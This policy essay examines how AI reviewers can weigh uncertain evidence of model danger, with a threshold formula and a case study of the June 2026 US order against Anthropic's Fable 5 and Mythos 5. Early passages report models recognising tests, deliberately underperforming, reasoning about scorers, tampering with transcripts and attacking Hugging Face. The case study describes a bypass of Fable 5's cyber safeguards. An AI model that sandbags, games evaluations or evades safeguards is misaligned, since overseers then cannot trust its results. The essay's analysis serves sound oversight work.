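A model can also fail a test by chance, even when it has the ability being tested. A model that succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts, as Claude Mythos Preview did at first, would fail five times in a row about 17 percent of the time. With ten attempts, the chance of no successes falls to about 3 percent. But more attempts don't help if they all use the same poor instructions.

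The choice of test also affects what a reviewer would conclude. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39 percent of the "Hard" cybersecurity challenges, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none in the top category, "Elite." The same model defeated Zero Energy, AISI's simulated network, in all 11 completed runs. These results are compatible because Irregular's challenges require finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware, while AISI's test requires getting through a simulated network. But someone who had seen only the Elite score might have concluded that the model was no threat to a well-defended target.

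Research from 2025 and 2026 found that leading models can often tell a test from ordinary use, and that some behave better when they think someone is evaluating them. Researchers also found that models can deliberately do badly when they have a reason to, which has been hard to detect reliably. A reviewer can make a test look more like ordinary work, read the model's reasoning for signs of suspicion, and check whether it does unexpectedly worse than an older model on one dangerous subject. None of these steps can rule out deliberate underperformance.

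A model that recognizes a test can also make itself look more capable than it is. The agents in the Hugging Face incident thought at length about how the scoring program would judge them, and at least a fifth of those METR studied showed a clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts. They were trying to look as if they had succeeded. A reviewer therefore has to consider whether a model might be hiding an ability or faking one.

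### A slower test that also left doubt

More time doesn't always solve the problem. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of whether AI helps beginners do laboratory work that could be misused. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and to leading AI models with their safety filters turned off. The other 76 had only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence.

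Only nine people finished the core set of tasks, four with AI (5.2 percent of that group) and five without it (6.6 percent). The difference was not statistically significant. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

A developer could truthfully say that this trial found no significant effect, but not that it proved there was none. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to finish. Because so few did, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success.

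Other results suggested that AI helped somewhat. In the AI group, 69 percent grew cells successfully, compared with 55 percent in the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. In an analysis added afterward, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 (a moderate hindrance) to 2.62 (a large benefit).

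The researchers published their results in February 2026, six months after the trial ended, by which time newer models had appeared. They warned against using the findings to estimate the most harm the best models could do. For a model launching in December 2026, the trial is evidence about models more than a year older. A reviewer can use the trial to question claims that a high score on a written biology test means a model is dangerous in a beginner's hands, but not to clear a new model.

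### Proving that an ability exists, or that it doesn't

If a model breaks into a well-defended network once, and the reviewer confirms that it didn't cheat, this shows that it can break into that network, even if later attempts fail. A positive result can still mislead if the network was too easy or a setup error gave the model a head start, as happened at AISI. But the reviewer can look for such problems in the records of a single run, often within days.

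To show that a model lacks an ability, a reviewer would have to rule out other explanations for its failure, such as poor prompts, inadequate tools, too little time, bad luck and deliberate underperformance. There is no complete list of these explanations, and new techniques for getting more out of a model may appear after its release. AISI described its Zero Energy results as "a floor, not a ceiling," because even a perfect score doesn't show the most a model can do.

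Similarly, one successful attack proves that a safeguard has a gap, while a week of failed attacks shows only that those testers didn't find one. A quick check can therefore confirm many of the claims that count against a model but very few of those that would clear it. If a developer says its model can't help an amateur make a biological weapon, after a week a reviewer can honestly report only that certain testers, using certain methods for a stated number of hours, failed to get such help.

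## Choosing the standard of proof and the restriction

After a week of checking, a reviewer will usually still be unsure whether a model is dangerous. How sure the reviewer needs to be before acting depends on how much harm each possible mistake would do. A mild restriction does little damage if the model turns out to be safe, so it needs less evidence than a severe one.

### The threshold formula

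Let p be the probability that the model is dangerous. Let H be the harm that a restriction would prevent if it is, minus any benefits the public would lose along with the harm. Let R be the cost of placing the same restriction on a safe model. On average, the restriction does more good than damage when

p × H > (1 − p) × R

which is the same as

p > R / (R + H)

Doctors use this formula to decide whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. If a treatment's benefit is nine times its harm, they should give it once the probability of disease passes 10 percent, according to *How do physicians decide to treat* (Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues, 2014). The study surveyed 41 people, nearly all practicing physicians, who became more willing to treat as the benefit grew relative to the harm. But a theory that also allowed for intuition and regret predicted their choices better than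 the formula did. Similar feelings may sway AI reviewers, because the public will blame them more for a disaster than for a delay. If they write down p, H and R, other people can see where caution has influenced the decision.

In *Likelihood Ratio Tests and Legal Decision Rules* (2013), the economist Louis Kaplow derives the same rule for licenses, drug approvals and other decisions about future conduct. He points out that the usual standards of proof depend only on how likely something is, not on the consequences of being wrong. A regulator may be right to refuse a nuclear plant a license because of even a small probability of disaster. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the rule to AI. A regulator who considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one should allow the release only if the probability of danger is about 1 percent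 or less.

### What the bail standard would imply

Courts don't define clear and convincing evidence as a percentage. *Legal Standards By The Numbers* (2016) surveyed 124 judges, almost all from state trial courts, and their average estimate was 73.4 percent. Kaplow uses 75 percent as an illustration. Setting R / (R + H) equal to 0.75 gives R = 3H, so a reviewer who adopts the bail standard assumes that restricting a safe model does three times as much damage as restricting a dangerous one prevents.

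The exact multiple is uncertain. A judge one standard deviation below the survey's average would require about 63 percent, which makes R 1.7 times H. A judge one standard deviation above it would require 84 percent, which makes R more than five times H. Some judges refuse to put a number on the standard at all, and one called the attempt "a search for fool's gold." But any standard of proof involves a view about which mistake is worse, even without a number.

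R = 3H is easy to defend for a person, because a harmless defendant in jail loses liberty and perhaps a job and a home. It is much harder to defend for a company's product. Suppose a restriction would prevent $1 billion in damage, the amount at which the FRONTIER Act starts to treat a risk as catastrophic. For R = 3H to hold, restricting a safe model would have to cost $3 billion. A developer with $12 billion in annual revenue takes in about $1.5 billion in 45 days, so a 45-day delay would have to cost twice the company's revenue for that period, even though it could go on selling its older models.

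But the developer's revenue is only part of R, because users lose too, especially if the government withdraws a model they already depend on. H may be smaller than it looks, because a restriction prevents little harm if criminals can get an equally capable model elsewhere. R could therefore exceed 3H for a model that hospitals rely on and that is only slightly more dangerous than its competitors. Kaplow notes that the ratio can vary by orders of magnitude in either direction, which is a good reason not to set one percentage for every case.

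The FRONTIER Act's "adequate evidence" standard has the same problem, though it requires less proof. The D.C. Circuit likened adequate evidence to probable cause, which the surveyed judges put at 49.7 percent on average. Read that way, the standard implies that the two mistakes are about equally bad, whether the Commerce Secretary orders extra monitoring or takes the model off the market.

### Users, speech and abuse of power

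Critics of government control over AI would say that this calculation leaves out the most important harms. Londoño (2026), in *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, an October article for the libertarian Cato Institute, warns that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits and endangers constitutionally protected expression. His July article, *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse* (2026), adds that unpredictable restrictions can disrupt businesses around the world that use the models. The James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, argues that a government able to block a company's revenue can demand concessions. It fears that a later administration could turn a condition about cyberweapons into one about what models may say.

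Courts have not settled whether the First Amendment protects a model's output. In *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, Bartholdi (2026) argues that Americans have a right to receive information from any source, and that a developer exercises editorial control when it chooses training data and guardrails. In *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, Salib (2024) disagrees, arguing that effective safety rules have to limit what models can output. If courts agree with Bartholdi, the government might need a much stronger justification than the formula requires. A reviewer can reduce this conflict by choosing restrictions that have little to do with expression. An order that stops a model from running attack programs on other people's computers raises fewer speech problems than one that stops it from generating text about computer security.

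The lost access and lost speech belong in R, and a reviewer who counts only the developer's revenue will restrict too readily. Abuse of power is harder to include, because a hostile official would also be the one estimating p and H. A high standard of proof constrains such an official somewhat, but a dishonest one can still inflate an estimate past 75 percent instead of 20 percent. A judge who sees the evidence and the figures is better protection. Similarly, Londoño dislikes formal approval systems but considers them better than the White House's improvised approach because they involve published reasons and a chance to appeal.

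The formula also leaves out how developers will react to it. In *Burden of Proof*, Kaplow (2012) explains that a standard of proof has to balance deterring harmful conduct against discouraging good conduct. This is another reason to begin with mild restrictions, which give developers less incentive to avoid tests or hide the results.

### An invented example

The figures in this example are invented. A developer wants to offer a new model to the public on its own servers. Before reading anything from the developer, the reviewer thinks there is a 5 percent chance that such a model is dangerous, or odds of 1 to 19.

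The developer then makes an adverse claim, that the model broke into most of its practice networks. The reviewer estimates that 60 percent of dangerous models would lead to such a report but only 10 percent of safe ones would, so the claim is six times as likely if the model is dangerous. The reviewer multiplies the earlier odds of danger, 1 to 19, by this likelihood ratio to get 6 to 19, or a probability of 24 percent.

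Next, an outside tester tries the model on the tester's own network, and the model breaks in. The reviewer judges this result to be four times as likely if the model is dangerous as if it is not. The odds that the model is dangerous rise to 24 to 19, a probability of 56 percent.

A rerun of the developer's own test would be much weaker evidence. With a ratio of 1.3, it would raise the probability only from 24 to 29 percent. Treating the rerun as fully independent would be a serious mistake because it would nearly double the reviewer's estimate of the danger.

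The reviewer is considering two restrictions. Limited access would let only vetted customers use the model, and full suspension would keep it from everyone outside the company except testers.

| Restriction | Harm prevented if the model is dangerous | Cost if it is safe | Better than no restriction above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited access | $800 million | $20 million | 2.4% |
| Full suspension | $1 billion | $200 million | 16.7% |

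At a probability of 24 percent, full suspension passes its own threshold, but limited access is the better choice. Suspension has an expected benefit of about $88 million, compared with $177 million for limited access. Suspension prevents a further $200 million of harm if the model is dangerous and costs a further $180 million if it is safe, so it is better only when the probability is above 180 / 380, or 47 percent. The developer's claim therefore supports limited access, with or without the rerun. The independent test raises the probability to 56 percent, which justifies suspension by a small margin.

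The bail standard would allow neither restriction, since 56 percent is well below 75. The model would go on sale with an expected harm of $558 million, even though limited access could prevent most of it for $20 million or less.

The example also implies that the reviewer should have limited access to the model before the developer said anything, because the starting probability of 5 percent was already above the 2.4 percent threshold. If the figures are right, every comparable model should start with vetted users, much as every new drug starts with a small trial. Anyone who finds that excessive should question the 5 percent or the assumption that limiting access does so little harm.

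### How the answer changes

This table changes one input at a time. The probabilities assume that the reviewer has both the developer's claim and the independent test.

| Change | Probability of danger | Suspension beats limited access above | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 47% | Full suspension |
| Starting probability is 1% | 20% | 47% | Limited access |
| The developer profits from the warning, so its claim has a ratio of 2 | 30% | 47% | Limited access |
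| Suspension costs $400 million | 56% | 66% | Limited access |
| Limited access prevents only $500 million | 56% | 26% | Full suspension |
| Both restrictions prevent ten times as much harm | 56% | 8% | Full suspension |

Limiting access is better than doing nothing in every row. Suspension would no longer be justified if the starting probability were lower, if the developer had something to gain from its warning, or if suspension had greater downsides than expected. But in the last row, the developer's unchecked claim would justify suspension, because 24 percent is far above 8 percent.

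Nobody has good data on the starting probability, since there have been few models and there is no agreed count of the dangerous ones. A reviewer should therefore try several plausible values. If the same restriction comes out best each time, the uncertainty doesn't matter much. If the best restriction changes, the reviewer should choose the milder one when it would still prevent most of the harm, and meanwhile run the test most likely to settle the question.

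### Restrictions from mild to severe

Limited access and suspension are only two of the options. The table lists six, roughly from least to most severe.

| Restriction | What the developer does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Extra monitoring | Watches for misuse and reports it quickly | The misuse has already begun |
| Blocked functions | Switches off certain abilities or tools | Users find a way around the block |
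| Vetted users | Serves only customers whose identity and purpose it has checked | Someone steals or resells an account |
| Delayed release | Waits until testing is finished | The developer's own staff still run the model |
| Suspension | Withdraws a model that is already in use | Users who depend on it lose it suddenly |
| Limits on internal use | Stops its own staff from running the model, except for testing | Work on fixing the model slows down |

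The standard of proof also varies in medicine. Clinicians may treat malaria even when it isn't very likely, because it can kill quickly, but want to be nearly certain of cancer before starting chemotherapy, according to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*. A reviewer could likewise order extra monitoring on a plausible claim alone, but should want independent evidence before withdrawing a model that people use every day.

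The ranking is only approximate. Blocking a model's main function for a year could burden a developer more than delaying its release for a week. The restriction also has to suit the danger. Vetting customers makes it harder for criminals to misuse a model, but does nothing to stop the model from escaping its developer's control. For example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, when no customer was involved. To guard against that danger, the reviewer may need to begin with limits on internal use, even though they are the most severe.

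Some developers already accept limits on internal deployment. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a framework under which public releases and "large-scale internal deployments" must wait for internal approval of the safety case. The evaluation also found no clear commitment to pause development if the safeguards fell short, so an outside reviewer shouldn't assume that the framework would stop training.

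A reviewer also needs to know how much harm a restriction would prevent, and developers have published little evidence on this. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) estimates the harm from cyberattacks under different forms of access. It uses a scale on which ordinary public access through a developer's servers is 1, vetted access is lower, and open weights may be higher. Under the paper's main assumptions, which are based on a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, access would have to fall to about 1.5 percent of the public level to keep the added harm under $1 billion a year.

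Anterola and colleagues chose many of those inputs themselves and describe the results as illustrative. Their list of what to measure is more useful than the 1.5 percent. To find out whether vetting works, an auditor would need to know how often the developer approves people it should reject, users get past the monitoring, and thieves take over accounts. A developer that proposes vetted access in place of a delay should supply those figures, because without them the $800 million in the invented example would be a guess.

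### Open weights

Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are released. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) explains that people who have downloaded the weights can modify the model without the developer's knowledge. They can also remove its safeguards. Monitoring, blocked functions and vetted access are then of little use, and a reviewer who finds a new danger can no longer restrict the model.

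This changes the formula's inputs a great deal. Suppose a dangerous model would cause $1 billion of harm a year, a 60-day delay would cost $30 million if the model is safe, and testing during the delay would reveal any danger. (These figures are also invented.) If the model runs on the developer's servers, the delay prevents only 60 days of harm, about $164 million, because the developer could launch now and withdraw the model when the results arrive. The delay is worthwhile if the probability that the model is dangerous is above about 15 percent. If the developer publishes the weights and criminals use them for three years, the delay prevents $3 billion of harm and is worthwhile above 1 percent. If the tests would catch the danger only half the time, that threshold rises to only 2 percent.

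The developer can still give some people access to the model during those 60 days. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes intermediate steps such as giving access to vetted researchers or offering the model through the developer's servers while evaluation of the weights continues. For models that cross a red line, it recommends suspending the release until a new evaluation. It also warns that risk estimates are more uncertain for open weights than for models on a developer's servers. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of openness that depend on demonstrated safety. Under either approach, most users could use the model while the developer kept the ability to withdraw it.

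The best argument against waiting is that the harm may come anyway. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) asks how long a delay holds back each kind of user, given any substitutes attackers have. If criminals can already download something just as capable, the delay may mainly hold back people who would use the new model for defense. This is a real possibility, since in August 2025 OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on a test of practical biology knowledge, and other leading open models did about as well.

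A reviewer should therefore compare a new open model with those already available. But *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a series of small increases in risk can add up to a large one, even when each release looks acceptable. If each developer's model is only slightly more dangerous than the last developer's, a reviewer who relies on this comparison could approve all of them. The reviewer can guard against this by also comparing each model with a fixed reference, such as the best open model of two years earlier.

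### What a provisional order should contain

Londoño complained in July that nobody knew what had made certain models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough. A provisional restriction should answer both questions on its first day. In the invented example, after the independent test, the order might read:

> From March 1, only the developer and outside testers may use this model, because it broke into two sets of practice networks. Two outside teams, working separately, will each spend five days trying to make the public version attack a defended network. Each team must first succeed with a reference model that has weak safeguards. If one team fails with the public version, the developer may offer it to vetted users. If both fail, the restriction ends. The reviewer will hire the teams by March 8, and the developer will give them access within two days. The order expires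 on April 15. The reviewer may renew it only because of a test result or incident that was unknown on March 1.

The restriction should last as long as the missing tests take, plus a few days for the developer to reply. If the test already exists, a few weeks should be enough. If the reviewer would have to build one, the restriction should end on the deadline for having the test ready, and a milder restriction should replace it if the test is late. The developer should get a prompt hearing without having to wait for the tests to finish.

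The thresholds determine the conditions for lifting the order. In the example, the probability of danger is 56 percent and the restriction should end when it falls below 2.4 percent, so the odds have to fall by a factor of about 50. Kaur considers a hypothetical testing team that would succeed against 90 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of safe ones. Each failed attempt by such a team would divide the odds by nine. One failure would lower the probability to 12 percent, where limited access is the best option, and a second would lower it to 1.5 percent.

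Real teams may be much worse at telling dangerous models from safe ones. If a team would succeed against 90 percent of dangerous models and 85 percent of safe ones, its failure would lower the odds that a model is dangerous by a factor of only 1.5. The reference model helps to establish the first percentage. The second is harder to estimate because it requires trying the same methods on models that are known to be acceptable. The two attempts also have to be separate. As Kaur explains, an expert who tries a hundred prompts, each building on the last, has run only one trial.

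A long list of standard prompts can also provide enough evidence when the failure is common. Suppose a dangerous model would comply with one harmful request in 100, and an acceptable one with one in 200. By Kaur's formula, about 780 refusals in a row to unrelated requests would lower the odds that the model is dangerous by the necessary factor of 50. If the rates were one in 10,000 and one in 20,000, it would take about 78,000 refusals. Variations on the same request provide less information. If the list had ten versions of each prompt and even a modest correlation between the answers, it would provide little more than half as much information as the same number of unrelated requests.

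A clean test can support a clearing claim, but only for failures that happen fairly often. Kaur calculates that for failures rarer than about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 clean prompts would not cut the odds in half. If an order required a clean set of prompts for such a failure, the developer either couldn't meet the condition or would prove almost nothing by meeting it. The reviewer should instead ask for other evidence or protection, such as skilled attacks by separate teams or a safeguard that removes the dangerous function entirely.

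### How a temporary restriction becomes permanent

Suppose the order has no testing plan. On April 15, the reviewer still has the developer's claim and one independent test, so the probability is still 56 percent. The formula gives the same answer, and the reviewer renews the order. The same thing happens in July and October. With 90-day orders like those in the FRONTIER Act, three renewals would keep a model off the market for about a year without anyone having decided to ban it, and by then the developer would probably have a newer one to sell.

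Several pressures favor restricting a model and keeping it restricted. As with bail, officials get more blame for a harmful release than for a needless restriction, and the restriction prevents the public use that might have shown the model to be harmless. The developer may stop arguing for the model once its engineers have moved on to the next one, and a reviewer with a long queue will be happy to leave alone a case no one is contesting.

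The bar on renewing a restriction without new facts is meant to stop this. An old claim is not a new fact, even if a more senior official repeats it, because the reviewer has already considered it. A new incident, a failed safeguard or a result from the planned tests would qualify. If the tests go ahead and produce nothing alarming, the reviewer has less reason to restrict the model.

A strict bar could let a harmful model reach the public merely because a test ran late. If the developer caused the delay, for example by refusing the testers access, the reviewer should be able to pause the deadline. If the reviewer caused it, the order could switch to the next milder restriction. In the example, the model would go to vetted users on April 15, which would prevent $800 million of the $1 billion in harm if the model turned out to be dangerous.

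Open weights need a different default, because an order that expires by accident could lead to a release that nobody can undo. When the order's time limit is reached, the developer could offer the model on its own servers but keep withholding the weights for one more fixed period. To extend that period again, the reviewer should have to persuade a judge, with the test results or an explanation of why there are none.

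## A worked case: the June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, the US government limited the release of a leading AI model for the first time. The order had no expiry date, gave no specific reasons, and set no criterion for lifting it. Officials issued it about a day after another company warned them of a flaw, without most of the protections of a bail hearing.

### Eighteen days

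Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was open to the public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive work.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic launches both models |
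| June 11 | Amazon's chief executive reportedly warns officials about Fable 5's safeguards |
| June 12, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives a letter requiring a license for any foreign person's access |
| June 12, about 10 p.m. | Anthropic has shut both models to everyone |
| June 26 | The Commerce Department partly lifts the requirement for Mythos 5 |
| June 30 | The Commerce Department withdraws the requirement for both models |
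| July 1 | Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide |

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter. It applied "until further notice" and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted in News Times. A foreign person here is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so the order also covered some Anthropic employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off Americans too.

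Lutnick apparently intended the letter to take the models offline. A US official told Axios that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called Lutnick that night after realizing it would have this effect, and that Lutnick replied that this was the goal (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026).

Reports differ on when and how far the government lifted the order. Some said Fable 5 was available again by about June 18, but Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) withdrew that claim from its brief because it could not substantiate it. S&P Global (2026) wrote in mid-July that the government had "partially reversed" the restriction.

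In a June 26 letter, Lutnick exempted Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees, but left Fable 5 restricted, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). In a June 30 letter, he wrote that a license was "no longer required" for either model, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). He announced the same day that the June 12 controls "are withdrawn," according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

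The legal restriction therefore ended completely after 18 days, although Lutnick kept the right to reimpose it if Anthropic broke its commitments. The confusion may come from Mythos 5, which Anthropic at first restored only to government-approved US organizations. Anthropic was still coordinating with officials about other partners, even though it no longer needed a license.

### A license requirement in a private letter

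Export controls limit the sending of sensitive goods and technology abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) usually sets them in published rules, but it can also send a single company an "is informed" letter requiring it to get a license for certain transactions. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The government doesn't publish the letters, and a broader public rule often follows.

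Lutnick relied on two provisions. One lets the department set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other, in BIS's regulations, allows an individual notice when there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The order, however, covered every foreign person in the world. The law firm Mayer Brown's analysis, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), concludes that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the finding of risk a factual basis. But the firm knows of no precedent for using these grounds to require a license worldwide.

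The main legal dispute is whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. Under the "deemed export" rule, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States has exported it to that person's home country. Handing over a model's weights would probably qualify. But Fable 5's users sent requests to Anthropic's servers and got answers back, without ever receiving the weights.

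Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat access to Fable as a release of technology. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology isn't by itself a release. It had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred, and Mayer Brown notes that those opinions were still on the agency's website. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law didn't cover it.

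The government has two possible replies. The first is that some of a model's answers might count as controlled "technology." In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) points out that the term includes information necessary to develop or use other controlled items, which could cover an answer that helped someone build a tool for cyberattacks. But most of Fable 5's answers had nothing to do with hacking. To justify blocking every answer, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards couldn't reliably stop the dangerous ones, so the legal question depends partly on the disputed facts.

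The second reply is that rivals can collect a model's answers and use them to train a copy, so access eventually gives away the technology. The *Harvard Law Review* essay answers that people can also reverse engineer ordinary software, yet the deemed export rule does not cover the machine-readable code that users receive.

Rozenshtein called the legal authority plausible, but Charlie Bullock of LawAI told Fortune that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground." No court decided who was right. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 but dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

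### What each side said about the flaw

Amazon's researchers found a way to get Fable 5 to do security work that its safeguards were supposed to block. Anthropic accepts this and says the model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

The two sides disagree about how much this mattered. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon," as Rozenshtein reports. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that administration officials went further, saying the workaround opened up the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model.

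On the day of the order, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the bypass as narrow and the flaws Anthropic had seen as minor, already known, and easy for other public models to find. Anthropic later reported that, in its tests, less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. It also reported that every model it tested, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

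Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but anyone with Amazon's report and access to those models could check it. If the result is right, the incident Amazon documented gave attackers nothing new, though the same method could still have released something worse. Finding out would require trying the method on tasks that only a Mythos-class model can do. Anthropic says the method exposed no such abilities. Officials have claimed the opposite without publishing a test to support it.

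### Who made the claim, and who checked it

A judge testing a proffer would begin with the people who saw the facts. Here, those people were Amazon's researchers, who ran the tests and wrote a report. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, reportedly passed on their findings.

Accounts differ on how he came to do so. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Jassy raised the matter during a scheduled call about something else, and that White House officials sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's leading models. Politico's *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) quotes a person who said Amazon was answering a request from the administration. Amazon has not confirmed either version.

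Amazon was a fairly credible source on whether the safeguards had a gap, because it had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and had little reason to make up a flaw that would hurt the company. But the gap was not necessarily dangerous, and Jassy's wider worry about all leading models was no reason to single out Anthropic's.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, denied that the government had simply acted on Amazon's word. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he told a House committee in July. He said the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks of the model spreading. When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that work belonged to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department.

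Kessler could be right even if Jassy's warning started the process, because a warning can lead to an evaluation. But the letter went out the day after Jassy spoke to Bessent, which left little time for one. A US official told Axios that the government ran its own tests once it realized the issue needed attention. A White House official told Politico that the administration had consulted the National Security Agency (NSA) about Amazon's findings and felt it had "proof." The NSA may only have read the findings and found them convincing, which is a much weaker check than repeating the tests. Kessler may instead have meant the government's earlier work on the model, since Anthropic says that US officials helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch. The public record doesn't show which of these he meant.

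Other companies may have corroborated the warning. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five called officials on June 11 and 12. Fox Business reports that five other companies testing the release found a workaround. If the companies found it independently, there was strong evidence that the safeguards had a gap, but if they were passing on Amazon's report, the government still had only one source.

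Anthropic supplied part of the case against its models. It had warned since April that Mythos-class models were too good at hacking for general release, and it said when it launched Fable 5 that no safeguard was likely to be perfect. The argument for the order required two claims. Anthropic was the main source of the claim that the underlying model was dangerous, and Amazon supplied the claim that people could get around Fable 5's safeguards. The order apparently began with other people's claims, but without Anthropic's earlier warning, the White House would probably have given little attention to a report about a few minor software flaws.

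### Whether Anthropic could answer first

Anthropic had a chance to reply before the order, though a poor one. According to a company source quoted by Axios, the government called at 1 p.m. on June 12 and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without further details. Amodei then joined three calls with senior officials and argued that the bypass was limited.

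Sacks says that Amodei refused to fix the problem (Albergotti, 2026, *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*), but a source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company never refused to fix anything. A fuller copy of the Politico report, *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), offers a likely explanation for the conflicting accounts. Officials wanted Amodei to withdraw the model, and he asked for more time and information without agreeing to withdraw it. Officials could easily have taken that as a refusal, while Anthropic saw it as a reasonable request for the evidence.

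Amazon had already told Anthropic about the flaw. But on the evening of the order, Anthropic said that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and it was still inferring which report had led to the decision. A defendant at a detention hearing hears the whole proffer and can ask a judge to reject it, whereas Amodei was arguing with the officials who wanted the model withdrawn.

They also made the decision. Axios reported that Lutnick acted at President Trump's direction. Kessler testified that the order did not go through interagency review and did not need to. The State, Defense and Energy departments normally review export license applications, so the government could impose the restriction with less review than it would give a company's request for a license under it. Unlike an arrest, the order did not need a judge's confirmation afterward.

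### Reasons and scope

Lutnick's letter cited laws but no facts about the models. Officials explained themselves only afterward, mostly through anonymous interviews and Sacks's posts on social media, and they gave several reasons:

- Fable 5's safeguards had a serious flaw.
- A group linked to China might have gained access to Mythos, according to Albergotti's source.
- Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" about the first problem.

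Each reason would justify a different response. A flaw in Fable 5's safeguards would justify restricting Fable 5 until Anthropic fixes the flaw. Suspected Chinese access would justify investigating particular Mythos accounts, but an Anthropic spokesperson said the White House never raised this in their conversations about the order. A company's attitude may be a reason to doubt its promises, but it is weak evidence of what a model can do.

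A fourth reason may have been a dispute over who had access to Mythos. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5's launch. The government had approved a list of 111 organizations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic later added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic says it quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. If this dispute was behind the order, even a complete fix to Fable 5 would not have resolved it.

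The scope of the order fits none of these reasons well. Amazon had reported a problem with Fable 5's safeguards, but the order also covered Mythos 5. It did not cover Anthropic's older models. It applied to allied countries as well as adversaries. "It even bans Canadians and Brits employed at Anthropic," the researcher Jimmy Goodrich complained in *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* (2026), a Reuters story in Arab News. Rozenshtein pointed out that some of those employees might have been needed to repair the flaw.

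A bail judge would have had to consider milder restrictions, which might have been enough here. The government later accepted two: it let approved organizations use Mythos 5, and it let the public use Fable 5 with tighter limits on security tasks. The limits on Fable 5 needed technical work, and officials had some reason not to rely on safeguards that had just failed. Restricting Mythos 5 to approved organizations needed no repair to the model, since its users were already a selected group, but the government still took two weeks to allow it.

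### How the order ended

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington within days. A US official told Axios that the company wanted to show it had already fixed the problem, but that CAISI and the NSA found its first changes inadequate. Anthropic then trained an improved classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks harmful requests. The company says the new classifier stops the method in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time but also blocks more harmless requests from programmers.

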